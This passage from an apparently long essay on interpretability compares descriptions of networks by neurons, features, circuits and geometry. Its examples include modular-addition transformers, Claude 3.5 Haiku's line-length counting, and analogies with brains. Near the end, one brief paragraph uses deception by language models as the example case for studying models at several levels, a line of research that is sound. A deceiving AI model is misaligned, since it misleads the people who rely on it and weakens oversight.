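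The network has far fewer features than neurons. For each of five frequencies k, one direction across the neurons carries the cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113 and another carries the sine, for a total of ten directions. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores use almost nothing else. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

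The researchers also measured how well the network would do during training if it could use only its five final frequencies. This improved long before its answers to new sums did, so the sudden jump in accuracy on new sums came after a gradual change inside the network. The list of features doesn't explain how the network gets from a and b separately to the cosine of their sum. A sparse autoencoder might not find these features, because their ten directions are active on nearly every input.

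The circuit supplies the missing step, a trigonometric identity. If x and y stand for 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, then

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

At frequency 14, the number 100 corresponds to an angle of 140.2 degrees and 21 to 216.6 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.768)(−0.802) − (0.640)(−0.597) = 0.998, which is the cosine of 356.8 degrees, the angle for 8.

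This requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. In two of the heads, attention to a rises with cos x − cos y (both angles shifted by a constant), and each head multiplies this attention by what it copies, which also contains cosines of a and b. The neurons then help form the required products, and the output weights apply the identity again to compare a + b with each c. The other two heads mainly strengthen the signals.

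The circuit description predicts which parts of the network multiply and suggests simplifying them. Replacing attention's usual S-shaped curve with a straight line slightly lowered the loss. However, the network only approximates the identity, and the identity alone does not explain how ReLU neurons approximate it.

In the geometric description, the shortest of the four, the network places the numbers around five circles and adds them by turning. This description predicts which numbers the network will confuse if it has only one circle. On the circle for frequency 14, for example, 0 and 8 are neighbours because 8 × 14 = 112, just short of a full turn. The obvious intervention is to remove some of the circles and see which sums fail. The description leaves out which parts of the network do the turning, and it assumes that the network turns anything.

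### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, questioned that assumption. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and called the method of adding angles the Clock. In one network they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, so the network could not use attention to multiply, but it also placed the numbers on circles and learned the task.

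They concluded that it used a different method, which they called the Pizza. It averages the positions of a and b, which gives the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8 itself. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and 2 and 8 lie on one line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to find the line. It can ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on by taking an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. For each circle, the score is

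|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The first factor, which the Clock's formula lacks, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs therefore have their midpoint at the centre, and the Pizza cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three circles. For the constant-attention network, the Pizza's formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from one circle, and the Clock's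 explained about 75 per cent. A wrong algorithm can therefore fit well enough to seem right if nobody tests an alternative.

The researchers also mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with more ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch to it. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only about 34 per cent of the researchers' one-layer transformers had circles in their embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. The others had lines or more complicated curves, and networks with two to four layers had circles even less often.

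McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Their 2025 paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describes a template common to both. The network picks several frequencies, and the neurons at each frequency respond to a group of candidate answers that includes the right one. Each group excludes some wrong answers, and only the right answer is in every group. They showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern.

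Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the shapes of representations in several hundred trained networks. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the input to each neuron before its ReLU. Whether a network had constant or ordinary attention, each group's activity lay on the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Zhong and colleagues had published two of these networks as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, formed a different shape, a torus.

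Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activity after the ReLU. A neuron whose input is cos x + cos y receives no products, but its nonlinear response can create them, just as (p + q)² contains the product 2pq. This does not account for the heads that multiply, so it is unclear how much those heads contribute. Some researchers still treat the Clock as established. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, from October 2026, bases a multilingual version of the task on the Clock.

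In networks trained to multiply modulo 113, the list of features depends heavily on the analyst's choice of axes. Earlier researchers found that these networks seemed to use nearly all frequencies, and took this as a sign of a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to how the numbers were ordered in the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, for example 9 × 81 = 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the network again has a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding exponents.

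### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters are already in the line, but its input is tokens, without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. When they gave it prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually predicted the line breaks correctly by the third line.

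In one example, lines could hold 50 characters and the current line held 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicted a line break. The researchers began with an attribution graph for this prompt, then looked for more features like those in it. They found ten features that track the number of characters so far in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts had wider ranges. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

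They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a single curve, twisted somewhat like a spring, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The features' directions lie along this curve. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths give a position between them, so ten features reproduce the whole curve with only slight kinks.

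A linear readout also recovers the count very accurately (R² = 0.985), although a single straight direction would be a poor way for Haiku to store it. Keeping 41 and 42 clearly apart along one line would make the vector for 150 very long, while giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct and all the vectors at similar lengths.

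The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. Haiku stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that both lie on a circle with 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. A head that turns the count forward by 10 degrees brings it to 94, only 6 degrees from the width, so the match is strong (a cosine of 0.99). A count of 20 ends up 50 degrees away, a weaker match (0.64). The same turn works for a count of 72 and a width of 80, because only the difference matters. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the edge.

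A single head of this kind gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Haiku therefore uses several heads, each with a different rotation, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Later in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it should not about 91 per cent of the time.

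The model also needs several heads to build the curve. Each of the most important heads in the first layer estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. One head's output is almost a straight line, but the outputs of five heads with different ranges sum to a curve.

Interventions support this account. Removing the count's subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count within the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line. The researchers also predicted a kind of optical illusion. In listings of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting may have to restart, and some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to these characters. Putting "@@" into the aluminium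 example without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two correct descriptions of the same thing, with the features acting as local coordinates on the curve. A circuit of features exciting one another and a rotation of the curve describe the same computation, apart from reconstruction error. They think the features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking a simple operation into many small interactions. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, a head's effect would be a table of 100 interactions in the feature description and a single rotation in the geometric one.

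But they found the curve through the features. When they first tried probing and patching, they did not know that Haiku stores the line width separately from the count, or that it stores the width at the line breaks. The geometric description was also possible because a character count is a known quantity that they could vary. For the meanings of words, they relied on features alone. Unlike the unstable dictionaries described earlier, dictionaries of different sizes gave features with very similar ranges, though some features split by line width.

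### Comparing the descriptions

For the network that adds modulo 113, the four descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Length | Accuracy | Intervention | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 433 formulas | Over 85% of each neuron's variation | Formulas in place of neurons raise the loss 3% | Periodic tuning recurs |
| Features | Ten directions | Over 90% of the variation along each direction | Removing them is worse than guessing | Frequencies change with the random seed |
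| Circuit | One identity and the parts that apply it | 95% of the variation in scores | A straight line in place of the attention curve lowers the loss slightly | Clock or Pizza, in dispute |
| Geometry | Five circles and a turn | Circles alone do not separate Clock from Pizza | Removing circles causes predictable errors in a Pizza network | Many networks have no circles |

The output formula uses only five frequencies and five weights to approximate more than 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. Describing the neurons takes at least a frequency and two phases for each, or about 1,300 numbers. In Haiku, which description is shorter depends on what each includes. The curve alone takes 900 numbers, six coordinates for each of 150 counts, while ten feature directions in the same space take 60, plus the features' tuning curves. The geometric description saves the most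 length when it replaces an account of the interactions between features.

Output accuracy is the least useful test for choosing between the Clock and the Pizza, since both give the right answers. Tests that remove part of the network separate them better. When only one circle was kept, the constant-attention network could not add certain pairs of numbers, and only an account of how it combined the two numbers could predict which pairs. Similarly, in Haiku, an accurate linear readout suggested the wrong shape, and knowing where the heads look led to the "@@" illusion.

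The general form of a description transfers between networks, but its contents do not. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random seed. All four used the same kind of formula, but one had frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another had 40, 44 and 53. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the original result and extended the approach to other mathematical groups. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses the symmetries of several modular arithmetic tasks to work out what geometry to expect before looking at a trained network, though a list of neurons could not be predicted this way.

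There is less evidence on transfer for line counting. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on openly available models and found that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. The sparse autoencoders it used also contained features with hill-shaped tuning to position in the line, like those in Haiku. The automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting, so a researcher who relied on the labels could have overlooked the right features.

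## How far the comparison between brains and artificial networks holds

Gurnee and colleagues likened Haiku's character-counting features to place cells in animal brains. Researchers often extend the comparison to whole schools of thought, matching dictionary features with single neurons, circuits with Sherringtonian pathways, and population geometry with Hopfieldian state spaces. The better these pairs match, the more artificial networks can add to the dispute about brains.

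### The three pairs

Dictionary features are an imperfect match for single neurons. Hu et al. compare gnostic and face cells with individual units in image networks that detect objects, and treat dictionary features separately, as a newer approach. He et al. liken Anthropic's first dictionary to neuroscience's move from single neurons to groups. Like a concept cell, a feature is rarely active and is named for the inputs that excite it most. But a feature is a pattern across many neurons, and an analyst's encoder calculates its activity. It reaches later layers only as part of a summed vector, whereas a concept cell sends spikes down its own axon.

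He and colleagues also compare polysemantic neurons to cells with mixed selectivity, noting that neuroscientists value mixed cells for the flexible readouts they allow, while interpretability researchers treat polysemantic neurons as an obstacle. The usual explanations also differ. Polysemantic neurons are attributed to superposition, which works only if the features that share a neuron rarely occur together, as with cat faces and car fronts. In Rigotti and colleagues' experiment, every trial had both a task and a picture, and the mixed cells helped because they responded to particular combinations. A researcher could therefore check how often the things a neuron responds to occur together to see which explanation suits it.

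Circuits match Sherringtonian pathways more closely, since both explanations consist of parts with roles and connections. The main difference is that the fibres of a reflex keep the same connections from one stimulus to the next, while an attention head copies from different tokens depending on the input. Barack and Krakauer doubted that connections between neurons could reconfigure fast enough for flexible thought, but a transformer's attention reconfigures the connections between tokens for every input. Biological pathways are not entirely fixed either. According to evidence cited by He and colleagues, chemical signals called neuromodulators can make one circuit perform different functions, and very different wiring patterns can perform the same function.

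Population geometry carries over well as a set of measurements, because distance, dimensionality and capacity have the same definitions in brains and artificial networks. It carries over less well as an account of computation. A Hopfieldian explanation has to include how states change, and a reading vector or a circular arrangement of weekday representations describes only where they lie.

### Reading and changing every part

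In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged, and look up the strength and sign of every connection. A wiring map of a brain would not show how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. Other researchers can also study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know one neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, but a neuroscientist who reads about an interesting cell in another laboratory's monkey cannot record from it.

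Being able to record every unit in an artificial network strengthens the case for circuits, and for explanations that name particular parts. Anyone can check a claim about one attention head in GPT-2 small. Neuroscientists have a practical reason to prefer things they can compare between animals, such as cell types and manifolds, but this reason does not apply to artificial networks. Barack and Krakauer claim that a trajectory in the brain would look the same from any sample of neurons, but this does not help an analyst who can record every unit.

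Dictionary learning depends even more on access to large amounts of activity. Anthropic trained its first dictionaries on eight billion activation vectors from 512 neurons, whereas Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice looked at 2,800 images. With eight features per neuron, the ratio in Anthropic's main example, a dictionary for those recordings would need 80,000 features, or about 29 for every image. Researchers who reduce the dimensions of brain recordings also usually expect fewer underlying factors than neurons, while a sparse autoencoder is built to find more, as He and colleagues point out. Both approaches may be reasonable for their data, since a monkey reaching to eight targets can reveal only a few factors and text from the internet can reveal a great many.

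However, access alone does not determine which unit a researcher should choose, as the lesions in the microprocessor showed. One of the advantages Olah described has also proved less secure than he thought. He argued that an image generated to excite a neuron shows what causes it to fire, because everything in the image is there for its effect on the neuron. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which such images had only a weak connection to the network's computation.

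Network size also affects whether researchers can study every unit. InceptionV1 reuses each neuron's weights across the whole image, so Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early visual layers, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. His team could study each of the 1,000. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, so researchers have to study a sample or automate the analysis, whether they choose neurons or features.

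### Activity without noise

A cortical neuron often fires a different number of spikes when the same stimulus is repeated. An artificial network that receives the same input twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. In a language model, randomness usually comes in only at the end, when a program picks the next word from the model's scores.

One argument for populations therefore does not apply to artificial networks. In the MT experiments, pooling many cells helped because it averaged out some of their noise, but a trained network has no such noise. Something else must explain why it spreads information over many neurons, such as the space saved by superposition. He and colleagues note that researchers can add as much randomness to a network as they like. Researchers could train the same network with and without noise to see whether noise alone makes it spread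 its signals over more neurons.

Very small differences can also matter when there is no noise. Suppose the activity along some direction differs by 0.1 between two inputs. If the noise had a standard deviation of 4, d′ would be 0.025 and an ideal observer would be right 50.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Without noise, the next layer can multiply the difference by 100 and use it to tell the inputs apart perfectly.

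Discarding the directions in which activity varies little often removes mainly noise from brain recordings, but in an artificial network it may remove part of the computation. In Claude, the J-space never held more than 10 per cent of the variance, yet suppressing it damaged complex reasoning. This weakens geometric explanations that keep only the few largest principal components. It also weakens explanations based on dictionaries, because the network may use the small part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

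### Layers, tokens and continuous time

Activity in the cortex changes continuously and can pass through the same cells many times. In GPT-2 small, no path from the input to a prediction has more than 24 steps, two for each layer, so a researcher can draw the whole computation as a finite graph. This favours explanations in terms of circuits. Drawing a brain's loops in the same way would mean repeating every neuron at each moment. The two-neuron memory described earlier would need 100 nodes to cover 50 units of time in steps of one unit. Describing it as a line attractor explains it better than that graph would.

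The way transformers store information also weakens the case for attractors in them. A brain that has to remember a number for a few seconds must keep some activity going or change some synapses, and a line attractor is one way to keep activity going. A transformer stores the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and its attention heads can read them hundreds of words later, so it does not have to keep them from fading.

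A language model has a loop when it generates text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But anyone can read that text, so the loop's state is much easier to observe than a hidden trajectory. This doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which match the dynamical view of the brain much more closely.

### Axes and cells

The coordinates of the residual stream can be negative, and nothing in the design of an ordinary transformer discourages mixing them. The arguments for treating neurons as a privileged basis therefore don't apply to the stream, where it is natural to look for directions instead, whether from a dictionary or a probe. The arguments still hold for the neurons inside the blocks, so a transformer provides evidence for both neurons and directions as units, in different parts of the network.

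In brains, recordings of single cells can show differences that are not visible in the geometry of population activity. Whittington and Dorrell give the example of place cells and grid cells, for which principal components analysis produces very similar pictures when a rodent explores an arena. But place cells fire in particular places and grid cells fire in a regular lattice, and this difference led researchers to model the two populations separately and explain their functions differently. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the example is slightly unfair, because other population analyses, such as how the activity changes in a new environment, would also distinguish them.

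Real neurons have distinct functional units and a rich chemistry that artificial neurons lack, as He and colleagues stress. If the branches of a real neuron do separate calculations, one cell would correspond to a small artificial network, and explaining that cell would cover more than explaining one artificial neuron. Whittington and Dorrell guess that branches, ion channels and spiking mechanisms do little to determine the brain's algorithms in most known cases, though they accept exceptions. If they are right, experiments on artificial networks could replace some costly animal experiments.

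He and colleagues suggest that functions may be easier to localise in brains than in artificial networks, because biological learning rules may produce more modular structure if they act more locally than the training of those networks does.

### Multilevel interpretability

He and colleagues propose to combine the approaches using Marr's three levels, with deception by language models as their example. At the level of computation, researchers would define deception, measure when a model deceives, and try to predict it from the input. At the level of procedure, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these combine. At the level of parts, they would trace the circuits involved. He and colleagues think that interpretability research has concentrated on parts and neglected computation. They quote Barlow, himself a proponent of explanation by single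 neurons, who wrote in 1961 that a wing would be mystifying to anyone who did not know that birds flew.

Their survey places decoding and population geometry at the level of procedure, and selectivity and ablation at the level of parts. Under this arrangement the rival schools would hardly conflict, because they would be answering different questions. The modular-addition networks are a counterexample. The Clock and the Pizza are rival procedures, and circles in the embeddings fit both, so researchers had to remove parts of the networks and look at individual neurons to argue about which procedure the networks used. Whittington and Dorrell likewise infer a procedure from single neurons. The levels are useful for sorting questions, but a question's level does not determine which unit to study.

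He and colleagues also admit that the levels can be hard to separate. Some image classifiers recognise objects by texture more than by shape. One researcher could describe the goal as recognising objects and the procedure as comparing textures, while another could describe the goal itself as recognising textures. Brains and classifiers would share a goal only under the first description.

### The unit as a hypothesis

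Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of neuron, feature, circuit or geometry as a hypothesis to test. They set out five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. For three of the six, they give examples from only one field, and the entries in italics supply the missing examples from other work.

| Principle | Brains | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how far a result depends on the measurement | *Eight narrowly tuned cells that encode one angle seem to need seven dimensions* | Patching results vary with how the researcher corrupts the input |
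| Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | Prefrontal activity still reveals the task after analysts remove single-cell selectivity | Selective units are sometimes unimportant and sometimes essential |
| Separate information that is present from information the system uses | Many visual areas reveal an object's category, but only some of their signals predict how people categorise it | Language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not need |
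| Separate mattering from having a particular role | Zebra finches lose their song after sudden silencing but recover after a lesion | Later heads make up for an ablated one, by amounts that vary with the input |
| Separate the roles of parts from their organisation | Two hemispheres of a mouse can each restore the other's plan for a movement | *Backup heads copy the name when the usual heads are disabled* |
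| Look for what stays the same when details change | *Different wiring patterns perform the same function* | Features differ between dictionaries, but the subspace they occupy recurs |

The mouse experiment, by Nuo Li and colleagues in 2016, shows why organisation has to be tested separately from activity. Cells in both hemispheres were active before a movement and predicted it. Recordings alone would therefore have given the two sides the same role, without showing whether each side maintained the plan with its own loops, both held spare copies, or each depended on the other. The activity recovered after the experimenters silenced one side but not after they silenced both, so either side could evidently hold the plan, and the connection between them could restore it.

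Hu and colleagues recommend testing a unit of explanation by looking at the neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a selective neuron should ask whether the population still performs the computation without it, and someone who finds a shape in the population's activity should ask whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour. This check has already changed the explanation of how Llama adds months. The model represents months in a circle, which suggested that it adds them by rotating around the circle, until Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that do the sum by ordinary addition.

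The weak point of Hu and colleagues' proposal is its stopping rule. They do not require an exhaustive search through every level, and they allow that several levels may capture different parts of a mechanism. A supporter of any unit could accept that outcome without changing their view. The proposal constrains the choice of unit only when a researcher says in advance what result would count against it, such as finding that a circular representation of the months plays no part in the arithmetic.

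Hu and colleagues also warn that a mechanism inside a model is a hypothesis about the domain that produced the model's data, and needs independent evidence from that domain. In the work on motion and colour, for example, Mante and colleagues' trained network had an approximate line attractor, but when Soldado-Magraner and colleagues later modelled the monkeys' own recordings, two different mechanisms fitted equally well.

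### Doubts about the tools

*Trading places*, the sceptical essay in The Transmitter, argues that the exchange of methods may not bring either field closer to understanding. Neuroscientists have taken up prediction from machine learning and use leaderboards to rank models by how well they predict neural recordings, while machine-learning researchers have turned to explanation and borrowed neuroscience's tools.

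The essay uses the drug L-DOPA to explain why prediction is not enough. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it also causes side effects such as headaches. A program might use the headaches to predict the relief, but treating the headaches would not change the relief. On the view the essay describes, a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds under interventions of this kind, so finding one requires measuring and manipulating the parts. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, has a similar worry. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), he compares prediction without understanding to the epicycles that astronomers relied on for a thousand years.

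The essay's case against the tools of explanation rests partly on complexity proofs for circuits, on interventions that identify the wrong location, and on the point that a low-dimensional summary can describe a model well on familiar data but fail on new data. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two units' activations, and the second unit is silent for every input the analyst tries. A summary that keeps only the first unit matches the network exactly on those inputs. If a new input gives activations of 1 and 4, the summary predicts 1 but the network outputs 5. Neuroscientists run the same risk when they fit a manifold to neural activity from a single task.

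The author concludes that these failures should worry neuroscientists about their own tools, which they still use for lack of better ones. The author also asked eight neuroscientists whether circuit mapping is an adequate framework for either field. The failures are not all equally worrying. The complexity proofs concern the worst case, and researchers caught the misleading interventions by running controls. They could do this because the network was open to inspection, which suggests that artificial networks can be useful to neuroscientists without closely resembling brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, had already proposed that neuroscientists try their methods on artificial networks, since they have little evidence that these methods find what matters.

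Testing a method on a network is a more modest aim than using the network as a stand-in for an animal. In another essay in The Transmitter, published in 2026, Marc Coutanche objects to calling artificial networks "model organisms", a comparison that Wang and colleagues made for GPT-2. He argues that the label ignores how much the shared evolutionary history of living species explains. A result from a mouse may apply to people partly because mice and people inherited similar brains, whereas a result from GPT-2 has to apply for some other reason, such as the shared constraints that Whittington and Dorrell propose.

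A tool that fails on a fully known network deserves less trust in a brain, but a tool that succeeds on the network may still fail in a brain because researchers have less information about the system. A fairer version of Lindsay's test would give the analyst noisy recordings from a few hundred of the network's units and withhold the weights. The analyst would then say which unit of explanation the data support, and researchers could check the answer against the complete network.
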